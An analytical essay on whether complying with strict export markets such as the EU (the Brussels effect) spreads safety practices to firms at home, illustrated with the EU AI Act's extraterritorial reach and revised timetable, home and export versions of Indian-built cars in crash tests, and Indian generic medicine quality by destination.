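# Whether export compliance spreads AI safety norms to firms in middle-income countries

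## How a foreign market's safety rule can reach practice at home

A country's safety rules apply to everyone who sells there, so a manufacturer from a country with looser rules has to meet them, at least for the goods it ships there. Meeting a foreign market's product or conduct rules in order to sell there is called export compliance. Legal scholars and political scientists have argued since the 1990s about whether the exporter's other customers also end up with the safer product or with a cheaper one that the strict market would reject.

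The answer matters a great deal to middle-income countries, because they often have firms capable of selling to Europe or the United States, while their own safety rules are newer, looser or less often enforced. The World Bank sorts economies into four groups by national income per person, and middle-income countries are those in the lower-middle group, such as India, and the upper-middle group, such as Brazil. The question now extends to artificial intelligence because the European Union (EU) has a general law on it, the AI Act, and a software firm in Jakarta or São Paulo that wants European customers has to take that law into account. Export controls, by which governments restrict the sale of chips and AI models abroad, are a different subject.

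### What an exporter can do

Suppose a firm in Bangalore makes a program that ranks job applicants. It has customers in India and wants some in Germany, where the law will require it to examine its data for bias, keep records and let a human overrule the ranking. Suppose also that Indian law requires none of this. The firm may give every customer the version it built for Germany, which applies the foreign standard to people whose own law does not require it (*extension*). It may instead keep that version for Germany and go on selling the old one in India (*separation*). Or it may decide that German customers are not worth the trouble and stay out of that market (*withdrawal*), which leaves its practice in India unchanged.

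*Paper compliance*, in which a firm holds the policy, notice or certificate but does not do the work it describes, can accompany extension or separation. This makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a firm can extend a document to every customer in the world at almost no cost.

*Internalisation* is more demanding. It means that the engineers routinely run the bias test on each new release and would keep doing so even if the last German customer left and no regulator ever asked for it.

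Firms that extend a foreign market's safeguard to their home products can look from outside as if they have internalised the norm, but mostly they have not. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), an account of how EU rules spread abroad, describes foreign firms that would often prefer another rule but adjust because losing the European market would cost them more. Bradford calls this "reluctant emulation". Such a firm keeps the safeguard at home for as long as one version is cheaper than two. If that changes, or the foreign buyer goes elsewhere, the firm has no reason of its own to continue. Finding the same product in two countries therefore does not show that the firm has internalised the norm. An observer would have to see what the firm does when the safeguard costs money and nobody abroad is checking.

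The field's vocabulary hides the difference between extending a standard and internalising it. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, writes that companies may "internalise" EU standards because their products then pass everywhere, but this describes extension. Extension may well lead to internalisation, because a firm that has trained its staff and bought its testing tools finds the next test cheaper, and habits form. But that further step needs its own evidence.

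### Bradford's five conditions

The best-known theory of why firms extend one market's rules to products they sell elsewhere starts from California. Carmakers and other businesses had to meet the state's strict standards to sell there, and economies of scale gave them a reason to build everything to the same specification. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, applied the idea to the EU and gave the phenomenon its name. Her later article lists five conditions for it: a large market, the capacity to regulate, a preference for strict rules, targets that cannot move away, and production that firms cannot easily divide between markets.

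Market size matters because a firm that stays out of a strict market gives up its sales there. The larger those sales are compared with the firm's sales at home and elsewhere, the stronger its reason to comply, so the same EU rule can matter a great deal to one firm and hardly at all to another. Bradford gives the example of an EU directive on the recycling of old cars and the toxic metals in them. It had little effect on American manufacturers, who sold virtually no cars in Europe, but it did affect Japanese and Korean manufacturers, who sold many. By the same reasoning, an Indian or Chinese firm with an enormous home market should feel less pressure to comply than a firm from a small country that depends on exports.

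A regulator cannot use a large market to influence foreign firms unless it can inspect, punish or exclude them. Bradford calls this ability regulatory capacity, and in 2014 she thought fast-growing Asian economies did not yet set rules for other countries because they lacked it. The regulator must also want strict rules, because only the strictest standard can serve as a single standard for the world. A product that meets it usually meets laxer standards as well. If one country is stricter on one point and another is stricter on a second, a firm that cannot treat the two markets separately may have to meet a combination of rules tougher than either law.

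The condition about targets is that they cannot easily leave the regulator's jurisdiction. Capital can leave a country that taxes or regulates it too heavily, but consumers mostly stay where they are. A rule tied to the place of sale applies to a firm wherever it puts its headquarters. Bradford therefore calls consumers an inelastic target, in contrast to companies choosing where to incorporate.

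All this makes exporters comply only for what they sell in the EU. The rule reaches anyone else only if the firm finds it impossible or unprofitable to make separate versions, which Bradford calls nondivisibility. Sometimes the obstacle is legal. When the EU blocked the $42 billion merger of General Electric and Honeywell, American approval became irrelevant, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Sometimes the obstacle is technical, as in Bradford's example of Google, which at the time had difficulty separating the data it collected in Europe from the rest. Most often it is economic. Dow Chemical announced that all its production would follow the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it sold the products. Some American farmers grow only the genetically modified crops that the EU has approved, because keeping two kinds of grain apart requires separate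 fields, machinery, storage and shipping containers.

Bradford says the effect stops where firms can vary production between markets at low cost. Car manufacturers, for example, fit different technology for different emission standards, and film distributors put region codes on DVDs. A company that obeys European labour law in Europe can still pay lower wages and give shorter holidays elsewhere, because a single worldwide minimum wage would bring it few economies of scale. She also notes that technical barriers give firms a motive to invent ways around them, which is more relevant to software than to grain.

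She is describing the *de facto* Brussels effect, in which firms change their conduct without any change in the law outside the EU. The *de jure* effect occurs when foreign legislatures adopt EU-style rules. In her account, the *de facto* effect often leads to the *de jure* one, because exporters that have already paid to meet the EU standard lobby their own government to impose it on local competitors that have not. She adds that formal adoption often fails to follow, but that when it does, the firms' earlier adjustment has already solved the problem of implementation.

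That last claim depends on the order of events. A government may copy an EU law before its firms have changed anything, perhaps to ease trade or because adopting a tested text is quicker than drafting a new one. Lawyers call this a legal transplant. The new law then applies to thousands of firms that never exported to Europe and never built the compliance departments that Bradford's argument depends on. Crum counts Brazil's data protection law among those inspired by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but the law's origin is little evidence of what a company in Recife does with its customers' data.

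### One version or two

Nondivisibility usually depends on a comparison of costs, which a hypothetical example can make exact. A manufacturer already makes a safe version of its product for a strict export market. Each safe unit costs *c* more than an ordinary one, and buyers at home would pay *p* more for it. The firm sells *q* units a year at home. Running two versions, with two sets of parts, tests and stock, costs it *K* a year.

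If the firm sells the safe version at home, it spends *c* × *q* more and takes in *p* × *q* more, so extension costs it (*c* − *p*) × *q*. If it sells the ordinary version at home, it avoids that cost and pays *K* instead. It therefore extends the standard when

*K* ≥ (*c* − *p*) × *q*

and separates when *K* is smaller. Let *c* be $100, *p* $20 and *q* 50,000. Separation then saves the firm $80 on each of 50,000 units, or $4 million, before it pays for the second version. If the second version costs $1 million a year, the firm separates and comes out $3 million ahead. If it costs $5 million, the firm extends, and home buyers get the safe product because denying it to them would have lost the firm $1 million.

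A larger home market makes extension less likely. With *K* at $5 million, the firm switches to separation once it sells more than 62,500 units at home, because the saving grows with every unit while the cost of a second version stays fixed. Low incomes also make extension less likely, since poorer buyers will usually pay less for safety, which lowers *p*. This suggests that large middle-income countries are a hard case for the theory.

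A firm that sells in the strict market takes on the smaller of the two costs, which is $1 million in the first case and $4 million in the second. If its exports earn less than that, after the cost of making the exported units safe, it does better to withdraw and sell only at home.

When *p* is as large as *c*, the firm extends the standard even if a second version would be cheap, because the standard covers its own cost. Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), argues for separating this case from extension driven by the cost of running two versions, and his test on American websites found that this cost explains less than most writers assume. This case may apply to AI. Crum argues that companies cannot create enough trust in AI by themselves, so regulation partly serves them by giving buyers a reason to trust their products. If buyers in Manila agree, *p* is higher than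 it would be for a car part. This argument is about what buyers may want and does not measure what they pay.

Software changes the usual size of these quantities. If a developer has trained its model to refuse to help build weapons, applying that refusal to users in Indonesia as well as France costs almost nothing extra, so *c* is near zero. Removing it for Indonesia would mean training, testing and maintaining a second model, so *K* is large. The developer therefore leaves the safeguard on everywhere.

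A firm has reason to apply a restriction only in the foreign market if applying it at home would lose revenue. For example, the EU's AI Act bans most systems that infer the emotions of employees at work. For a firm that sells such a feature, *c* is the income it gives up on each customer, and *K* is the cost of geofencing, which means checking where the customer is and switching the feature off in the EU. Geofencing is cheap. Many real safeguards fall between the two examples. A filter that screens a model's finished answers, for instance, is separate software that an operator can set differently for each country.

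### What EU law requires of foreign firms

Two EU laws matter most for these choices, and both cover some activity outside Europe, but not all of it. The GDPR has applied since May 2018. Under Article 3, it covers the handling of personal data in the course of an EU establishment's activities, wherever the handling takes place. It also covers a firm with no EU establishment if that firm offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Frankenreiter notes that the GDPR does not govern dealings between American businesses and American consumers. It also does not govern dealings between an Indian firm with no European establishment and its customers in India, so a firm that gives those customers European privacy rights does so by choice.

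The AI Act works in a similar way. According to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* page, it applies to anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also applies to firms outside the EU whose system never enters the EU, if its output does. The law would therefore cover a company in Manila that screens job applications on its own computers and sends a shortlist to an employer in Berlin. According to the European Commission's *Recital 22* page, this is meant to stop European firms from escaping the rules by contracting the work out.

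Two details limit this reach. First, the recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article requires only that the output be used there. The difference may matter a good deal to a supplier whose client forwards results to a European affiliate without telling the supplier. Second, Bartylla points out in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* that the output rule covers AI systems but not general-purpose models, the large models that other firms adapt to many uses. A model developer comes under the Act by placing its model on the EU market.

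The fullest duties fall on high-risk systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education, or in the safety functions of certain regulated products. Articles 9 to 15 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the AI Act's formal title, list what the provider must do:

- run a risk management system (Article 9);
- govern the quality of its training and test data, including checks for bias (Article 10);
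- write technical documentation (Article 11);
- make the system log events automatically (Article 12);
- give the organisations that use the system adequate instructions (Article 13);
- build in the means for a human to oversee and override it (Article 14);
- reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

The decision rule gives different results for different duties. A firm that has cleaned up its training data for Germany would have to train a second model to keep using the worse data for Indian customers, so Article 10 seems likely to be extended to other markets, as does much of Article 15. Human oversight may extend only in part. The override button comes with the product everywhere, but someone must be paid to watch the screen, and an employer in Bangalore with no legal duty to pay for this may leave the button unused. This staffing requirement resembles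 Bradford's example of labour standards. Documentation takes little work to extend once it is written, which also makes it the easiest duty to meet only on paper. A single exporter could therefore apply part of the Act everywhere and the rest only where required, and a study that measured only whether the firm "complies globally" would miss this.

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act. Article 53 requires them to document the model, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as carrying systemic risk, Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. Most of these duties apply to the model before any particular customer uses it, which gives providers a reason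 to make a single version for all markets, although they can still withhold a model from Europe or release it there later.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The timetable has moved, and the date that many accounts give for the high-risk duties is out of date. The Act originally set 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that date with two later ones. The current version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these stages:

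| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of these, of the prohibitions and of the duties on AI literacy and general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; deadline for older generative systems to mark their output as artificial |
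| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI inside regulated products |

In December 2026, the general-purpose model duties are in force and authorities can enforce them, but Articles 9 to 15 do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review, those articles now take effect in 2027 for stand-alone uses such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and in 2028 for products such as medical devices and toys.

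Press reports that the high-risk rules apply from August 2026 repeat the original schedule, which also appeared in an earlier edition of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The amendment that changed this schedule was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Euronews' headline *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), published on 2 August, is consistent with the new schedule because it concerns models, not high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, also describes the Act as applying in part now and in full in 2028.

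The delay arose because the technical standards firms were to rely on were not ready. These standards translate the Act's general wording into tests and procedures, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline. The European Commission argued that without the standards, companies would not know what to do and authorities would not know what to check. The European Union also cites the slow creation of national authorities. In Bradford's terms, the EU had the market and the strict rule before it had all of the regulatory capacity.

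Because of the delay, a firm in India or Vietnam that tests its hiring software to the standard of Articles 9 to 15 today is preparing for a future duty, and its behaviour may change when that duty takes effect. Some products may remain exempt after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the EU market before the new date is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, and one lawfully sold unit extends the exemption to later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An exporter of other systems that enters the EU market before December 2027 and leaves its design alone can therefore keep selling there for years without meeting the high-risk duties, though few AI products stay unchanged for that long.

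## Cars built in India for home buyers and for export

Long before AI firms did, carmakers had to choose between making one version of a product for all buyers and making separate versions for home and export. Their choice is easy to check, because a tester can buy the home and export versions of a model and crash both. India is a useful case because its factories supplied buyers at home and abroad, yet in 2014 Indian law did not require new cars to pass the United Nations' basic crash test. India was then the world's fifth-largest producer of passenger cars, according to Global NCAP's *UN Crash Test Standards Would Make Cars Safer In India*.

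### The 2014 crash tests

Global NCAP is a British charity that supports new car assessment programmes (NCAPs), which crash-test cars and publish ratings of up to five stars. In October 2013 it crash-tested five small Indian cars at a German laboratory, and announced the results in Delhi on 31 January 2014, according to Global NCAP's *SAFERCARSFORINDIA TIMELINE*. The five were the Maruti Suzuki Alto 800 (India's best-selling car), the Tata Nano, the Ford Figo, the Hyundai i10 and the Volkswagen Polo. They made up about a fifth of the new cars sold in India the year before. All five scored zero stars for protecting adults, according to Global NCAP's *Crash Tests Show India’s Cars Are Unsafe*.

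In the rating test, a car carrying dummies hits a barrier with part of its front at 64 km/h. The UN test, a legal minimum, is similar but runs at 56 km/h. Crash energy grows with the square of the speed, so the car has to absorb about 31% more in the rating test, and a car that passes the UN test can still do badly in the rating. Global NCAP therefore checked the five models against the UN test too. Without airbags, only the Figo passed, and it passed because the dummy's head narrowly missed the steering wheel.

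Global NCAP chose to test the cheapest version of each model, and none had airbags as standard. The base version shows how much protection buyers get without paying extra, so it is the relevant one for judging whether a foreign standard has reached ordinary customers at home. But the zero-star ratings do not describe the more expensive versions, and some Indian buyers did pay for airbags.

Volkswagen withdrew the Polo without airbags from sale in India as the results came out, and asked Global NCAP to crash-test a version with two airbags, which scored four stars. Airbags could make that much difference because the Polo's body had held its shape. The bodies of the Alto, the Nano and the i10 had collapsed to varying degrees, and Global NCAP judged that airbags would not have reduced the risk of serious injury in those cars.

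In a second round of tests in November 2014, the Datsun Go and the Maruti Suzuki Swift also scored zero. The Go was a new design that Nissan had launched that year, and David Ward, then Global NCAP's secretary general, said its body was so weak that fitting an airbag would be pointless. The Swift's body was also unstable, but Global NCAP thought airbags would help.

A car can therefore score zero because its maker left out equipment, which can be added to an existing car fairly quickly, or because the maker designed a weak body, which takes new parts, stronger steel or different welding to fix. The difference matters when comparing home and export versions, because offering two equipment lists costs a maker much less than producing two bodies.

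### The same model in different markets

The Renault Duster offers the cleanest comparison. In 2017 the basic Indian Duster, which had no airbags, scored zero stars, and a version with an optional driver's airbag scored three. Latin NCAP, the sister programme for Latin America, had already given a single-airbag Duster four stars under the same criteria. Global NCAP's *Renault Duster Scores Zero Stars In Its Basic Version* (2017) attributes the difference to the Indian version's smaller airbag. Because of its size, the driver's head missed the airbag's centre and was at more risk of hitting the steering wheel.

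The Renault Kwid's body also differed. Global NCAP crash-tested three Indian versions in spring 2016 and gave each zero stars (Global NCAP, 2016). The first version's passenger compartment collapsed. Renault then reinforced the structure, but the testers found that it had done so only on the driver's side. A later version, with a driver's airbag and a device that tightens the driver's seat belt in a crash, earned one star that September, according to Global NCAP's *Limited Progress From The Renault Kwid And An Encouraging Showing* (2016).

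Fourteen months later, Renault's Brazilian-built Kwid scored three stars in a harder test that included a side impact. It had side airbags and extra structural reinforcement compared with the Indian car, according to Latin NCAP's *Most requested test of the year* (2017). Alejandro Furas, Global NCAP's technical director, said his team had stripped both cars and found far more reinforcement in the Brazilian car's A-pillar, the post between the windscreen and the front door. He also believed that manufacturers used cheaper steel and poorer welding in some markets, according to Autocar Professional's *Global NCAP calls out global safety disparity, urges minimum standards* (2021). Renault's alliance with Nissan and Mitsubishi did not respond.

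The Kwid comparison shows what a multinational did with two factories, because Brazil's Kwid was not an Indian export. The Maruti Suzuki S-Presso comes closer to showing what an Indian plant does when it serves two markets, because Maruti built both versions in India. Global NCAP gave the Indian-market car zero stars in 2020, mainly because of the load on the passenger's neck. Only the driver had an airbag. *Suzuki S-Presso rated three stars for adult occupant protection in South Africa* reports that the South African version scored three stars in June 2022, narrowly avoiding two. That version had two airbags and seat-belt pretensioners, which the Indian car had lacked, according to CarDekho's *Made-in-India Suzuki S-Presso Safety Rating Improves, But Bodyshell Still Rated Unstable*. Testers found both bodies unstable, and the export version appears to have put better equipment in the same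 shell. Both cars got two stars for protecting children.

Those tests were also two years apart. Autocar India's *Maruti Suzuki S Presso for South Africa market gets 3 star GNCAP* (2022) reports that by the time the South African result came out, the Indian S-Presso also had two airbags as standard. The results therefore show a gap between the Indian car of 2020 and the export car of 2022, but they are little evidence of how the cars on sale in the two countries differed at any one time.

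Brazil and South Africa are not as strict as the EU, and there is less evidence on exports to strict markets. CarDekho, reporting on the 2014 failures, said that airbags and anti-lock brakes were standard on the exported model but not on the Indian base version. Autocar Professional noted that the Dacia Spring, an electric car closely related to the Kwid, would need significant structural upgrades and added electronic safety systems before it could go on sale in Europe. Both reports are consistent with separation between home and export versions, but neither compares the two versions in a crash test.

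Global NCAP also campaigns for stricter rules, and it chose which cars to crash. Its paired tests prove that some manufacturers sold unequal versions, but they cannot show how common the practice was.

### Why stars from different programmes do not compare

The Mahindra Scorpio N, an Indian sport utility vehicle, received five stars from Global NCAP in 2022 and zero from the Australasian programme, ANCAP, a year later. Barretto (2023) explains in *Why ANCAP gave Mahindra Scorpio N a zero star rating* that the Indian and Australian cars are similar but the tests differ. ANCAP adds a full-width frontal crash and a sideways crash into a pole, and it scores driver assistance systems such as automatic braking, which the Scorpio N did not have. ANCAP gave the car 44% for protecting adults and zero for safety assistance.

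The same caution applies to the Kia Seltos, which had three stars in India and five in Australia. *Government Asks Carmakers To Stop Downgrading Safety Standards In India* (Tarun, 2021) presents this difference as a sign of downgrading. Kia may have sold a weaker car in India, but ratings from two different programmes cannot establish that. The meaning of a rating can also change within one programme. Global NCAP toughened its Indian test in 2022, so the S-Presso's one star under the new rules, reported in Global NCAP's *Mahindra scores a welcome five star safety rating while Maruti Suzuki disappoints*, does not mean that it had become worse than the three-star export car. A fair comparison needs the same test or an inspection of the parts, as with the Duster's airbag and the Kwid's pillars.

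Mahindra sold much the same Scorpio N in both countries, but that uniformity alone doesn't establish extension. A manufacturer can also end up with one version by exporting its home car wherever foreign law allows it.

### The manufacturers' defence

Maruti Suzuki and Nissan replied to the 2014 results that their cars met Indian safety standards, which was true. The American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an associate member of Global NCAP, wrote in *Global NCAP tests show how cars sold in India fall short* (2014) that selling such cars was "perfectly legal" because India did not yet require the UN tests. The firms' defence comes close to admitting that Indian law set the level of safety for Indian buyers, whatever the firms did for foreign ones.

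The industry's association, SIAM, called the tests "scaremongering". Its director general, Vishnu Mathur, argued that traffic moved more slowly in India than in rich countries (Business Standard, *Siam defends safety record after failed global tests*) and that even Europe's legal test ran at 56 km/h, not 64 (Business Today, 2014). He was right about the European test, but four of the five cars in the January round had also failed at 56 km/h. Average traffic speed is also a poor guide to the speed of fatal crashes, and by 2017 India allowed cars to go up to 100 km/h on some roads.

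Price was the better argument. Business Standard reported that Indian buyers tended to be unwilling to pay for safety features, and Mathur warned that compulsory crash tests would force makers either to add airbags and raise prices or to take models off sale. Automotive World recalls that Andy Palmer, then a senior Nissan executive, thought it "absurd" to demand that emerging markets adopt European standards overnight. The one piece of evidence on the other side comes from Toyota, which made airbags standard on all its Indian models in November 2014 and reported eight months later that its sales had risen 19%. Airbags therefore did not ruin Toyota's business, but nobody separated their effect on sales from that of new models, advertising or a growing market.

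Global NCAP and its allies replied that the industry already had the ability. Rohit Baluja, president of India's Institute of Road Traffic Education, said in the charity's January 2014 announcement that many Indian cars made for export already met the UN standards. According to CarDekho, Ward repeated the point in 2015 and concluded that makers could easily meet the standards in cars sold in India too. Neither man named the models or gave crash results for them in these statements, so the claim rests on the word of informed campaigners. If they are right, Indian factories could already build safe cars. That would strengthen the argument about price, because the decision rule predicts that a firm will withhold a safer design from home buyers who will pay little for safety.

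### What narrowed the gap

Public ratings influenced carmakers before India had any crash rule. Volkswagen stopped selling the Polo without airbags as the first results appeared. In March 2015, after meetings with Global NCAP, Nissan's Datsun brand confirmed better steel and front airbags for the Go. In December 2018 the Tata Nexon became the first car in the Indian campaign to reach five stars, when Indian law did not yet require a driver's airbag. Tata and Mahindra, both Indian-owned, went furthest beyond the legal minimum, and in 2020 Global NCAP cited them as examples for Maruti Suzuki to follow.

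The law followed in steps, which Global NCAP dates as follows.

| Date | What Indian law began to require of cars |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | Front and side crash tests for new models, with a second stage in October 2019 |
| April 2018 | Anti-lock brakes in new models, and in all cars a year later |
| July 2019 | A driver's airbag, front seat-belt reminders and a speed warning in all cars |
| April 2021 | Two front airbags in new models |
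| 31 December 2021 | Two front airbags in all cars |

These rules set a minimum safety standard for the cheapest cars, which voluntary improvements had not done, but the standard was low. The S-Presso scored its zero in 2020, when the crash rules were already in force. As late as April 2024, Global NCAP gave the Mahindra Bolero Neo one star and the Honda Amaze two, although both had the two airbags required by law. One reason is that the rating test is still run 8 km/h faster than the legal one (Punjabi Jagran, 2026).

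The Indian government then took over the ratings with its own voluntary programme, Bharat NCAP, which published its first results in December 2023. A test costs carmakers about 6 million rupees per model, compared with roughly 25 million abroad, according to The Pioneer's *Cars will face tougher safety checks from 2027* (2026). Of the 37 rated cars now on sale, 35 have five stars for protecting adults, and the Maruti Suzuki Baleno and the Citroën Basalt have four, according to Singh's *Every car crash tested by Bharat NCAP so far*. Bharat NCAP tested 30 of the 37 in 2025 or 2026, and all of those except the Baleno got five stars.

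That is a remarkable change from 2014, but the list makes the market look safer than it is. Manufacturers decide which cars to submit, and only 12 of about 18 have submitted any, according to an official at the conference covered in Prokerala's *Bharat NCAP 2.0, PM-RAHAT will advance road safety in India* (2026). Bharat NCAP also often crash-tests an expensive version of a car and applies the result to the whole range, as it did with the Tata Sierra EV. Global NCAP had started with the cheapest version. Bharat NCAP did, however, test the base version of the Maruti Suzuki Dzire, which got five stars.

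Some of the improvement is structural. The Kia Syros uses the same platform as the Hyundai Grand i10, which got two stars from Global NCAP in 2020, but Kia reinforced the platform and added many parts of heat-hardened steel to the body. The Syros got five stars in April 2025. Nearly all the cars in Singh's list also exceed the legal requirements for equipment, with six or more airbags as standard. The government drafted a rule requiring six, but postponed it and then withdrew it in September 2023. The rule therefore cannot have compelled makers to fit them, although the threat of it may have influenced designs already under way. Ratings and competition between makers are the more likely cause.

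No study separates the effect of the ratings from that of the rules. The ratings and rules overlapped for years, and the ratings helped create the political pressure for the rules.

### The gap in 2025 and 2026

The gap has reversed for at least one model. In late 2025, the Indian-built Hyundai Grand i10 for South Africa scored zero stars for adult protection, according to Global NCAP's *Hyundai falls short with zero star result in Africa*. It had two front airbags, no side airbags and no electronic stability control (a system that brakes individual wheels to stop a skid), and its body was unstable. The version Hyundai sells in India has six airbags as standard, according to NDTV. This compares only the cars' equipment, so it does not show how many stars the Indian version would have earned in the same test.

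Hyundai's defence of the car in South Africa repeats SIAM's from 2014. In The Citizen's *Hyundai responds to Global NCAP*, the company says that the car meets all 53 of the country's legal requirements and that outside ratings do not override them. South Africans bought 17,201 of the cars in 2025.

The Toyota Starlet, also made in India for South Africa, scored zero in 2026. Toyota told the testers during the assessment that it was updating the car, and a version with side airbags has since gone on sale in South Africa, according to Global NCAP's *Starless*.

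Indian buyers may still get less safe cars than buyers in richer markets, but now mainly in terms of systems that prevent crashes. Bharat NCAP currently rates how well a car protects people in a crash. A second version, due in October 2027, will also rate how well the car avoids one. A draft rule would require automatic emergency braking in new models from October 2030 and in all cars from October 2032, according to Autocar India's *MoRTH proposes mandatory emergency braking for all cars from October 2032* (2026). Other new crash norms will take effect in phases from October 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *India's tougher crash tests for carmakers and the Bharat NCAP star rating* (2026). None of the matched pairs above compares a current Indian model with the version sold in Europe, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

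### Whether exporting changed the home models

The order of events suggests that exporting alone did not make cars sold in India safer. If Baluja and Ward were right, many Indian-built export cars already met the UN standard in January 2014, when most of the popular home models in the first tests failed it. The home models changed after the ratings and the rules arrived. Hyundai had by then fitted six airbags in the Grand i10 for Indian buyers, but it left four of them out of the car for South Africa. If the safer specification had become the company's normal practice, the South African car would have had it too. The equipment seems to have depended on what the country of sale demanded.

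Exporting may still have helped indirectly. Engineers who had designed a car for a strict market presumably found it cheaper to meet India's later rules, though nobody has measured this. Reformers could also point to the export cars when arguing for change. According to Global NCAP's timeline, Krishan Pal, a junior transport minister, said in November 2014 that India should demand safety in the cars it sold at home as well as in its exports.

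In Bradford's account, firms that have paid to meet a foreign standard press their own government to impose it on local rivals. India's car exporters mostly did not do this. The industry association attacked the tests, and the chairman of Maruti Suzuki argued against Global NCAP's recommendations, probably because the big exporters were also the big sellers of cheap cars at home, and a strict domestic rule would have affected their own best-selling models. An Indian AI firm that earns most of its money abroad might lobby differently, since it would have few cheap domestic products to protect.

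Carmakers are more likely than AI developers to make separate versions for different markets. A carmaker saves money on every airbag it leaves out, but a developer doesn't save money by removing a safeguard already trained into a model. The closest AI equivalent of an airbag is a separate filter or a human reviewer. Renault even made the Kwid's body differently for Brazil, although a car's body, like a trained model, seems too expensive to make twice. But Renault was already building the car in two places, which gave it an opportunity to change the design that a developer serving every country from one model doesn't have.

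The safety gap between Indian cars built for home buyers and for export became public because outsiders could buy the cheapest home version, run a standard test on it and publish a score that any buyer could understand. The equivalent for AI products would be to run the same safety tests on the versions of a service that customers get in Mumbai and in Munich. A certificate or test report for the European version would be as poor a guide to the Indian version's safety as an export car's crash test was to the Alto's.

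## Indian medicines for strictly and loosely regulated markets

Medicines are a harder test than cars of whether a foreign rule changes practice at home. All cars of one model share a design, so buyers can learn a good deal about them from a single crash test. Medicines are made in batches, and the safety of each batch depends on whether the staff tested the raw materials, cleaned the equipment and recorded the results truthfully. Patients cannot check any of this, and a tablet with half its proper dose looks the same to them as a good one.

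India supplies about a fifth of the world's generic medicines (copies of drugs whose patents have expired), according to *Pharmaceutical quality and cost-effectiveness of branded versus generic medicines*. Its manufacturers sell to the United States and Europe, to countries whose regulators check much less, and to patients in India.

The rule for choosing between one version and two predicts considerable separation between these markets. Buyers will pay little extra for quality they cannot see, so *p* is close to zero, and a plant saves money on every test it skips. *Relationship between Prices and Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Manufacturers*, a 2024 study of medicines sold in Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria, reports prices consistent with a low *p*. Generics from Nigeria, Kenya, India and China cost much the same, yet the share of substandard samples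 (those that failed their quality specifications) ranged from 15.0% for Kenyan products to 28.9% for Nigerian ones.

### How a foreign regulator approves a plant

A company that wants to sell a generic in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) which plant will make it. The FDA can inspect that plant before approving the product and again afterwards. It judges the plant against "current good manufacturing practice", rules on premises, equipment, testing, staff and records. Its approval covers a particular product made at a particular plant, and it may never inspect the company's other plants.

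Poorer countries can work the same way. Ghana's medicines regulator lists the foreign plants it accepts, with each plant's address, the types of product it may supply and the date its approval expires (Ghana FDA, 2026). Glenmark's plant in Nashik may supply tablets, capsules, liquids and skin preparations until October 2027, while Glumex's plant in Thane district may supply only solid medicines taken by mouth.

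A company with several plants can therefore supply strict markets from an approved plant and all other markets from one that holds only an Indian licence. It may also supply both from one building but vary the raw materials or the testing. Large manufacturers tend to own several plants, which keeps the cost of running two versions (*K*) low. But an approved plant with spare capacity may also make tablets for India with the same staff and equipment, so its Indian customers get much of the foreign standard without asking for it. Researchers would need to buy and test the medicines to find out which happens more often.

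### Whether quality varies with the destination

In the best-known study, *Poor-Quality Drugs and Global Trade* (2016), Bate, Jin and colleagues tested 1,470 samples of antibiotic and tuberculosis tablets and capsules labelled as made in India. The samples had been on sale between 2009 and 2012 in Africa, India and five middle-income countries outside Africa. Of these samples, 10.9% failed a basic test for the active ingredient. Most of the failures, 7% of all samples, contained too little of the right ingredient.

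These underdosed medicines were more common among unregistered products in Africa than in India or the other middle-income countries. Africa might simply buy from India's worst manufacturers, so the team also compared samples of the same drug from the same named manufacturer in different places, and the difference remained. They concluded that Indian firms, or the traders who export for them, probably choose quality according to where the medicine is going.

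This is evidence of separation, but it has weaknesses. The study included no medicines bought in the United States or Western Europe, so it did not compare a product from an FDA-approved plant with the same firm's product for India. The label names a manufacturer but does not prove who made the tablet, and *Surveillance for falsified and substandard medicines in Africa and Asia* notes that the stated country of origin of a falsified medicine may also be false. Heat in a warehouse can weaken a drug that left the factory in good condition. A test for the active ingredient does not detect a poisonous contaminant.

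Indian patients also got better medicines than African buyers of unregistered products, which complicates the usual picture of a strict export market and a neglected home one. If firms were varying quality by destination, they seem to have done so according to how closely each market checked it, and India's checks were not the weakest.

When the study first came out as a working paper, the India Brand Equity Foundation, on behalf of the government, accused the researchers of a "smear campaign", according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *India accuses American Enterprise Institute researchers of "smear campaign"* (2014). That article describes the team as coming from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, but only two of the four did. The other two worked at the universities of Maryland and Ottawa. The researchers' politics matter more because nobody has repeated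 the comparison.

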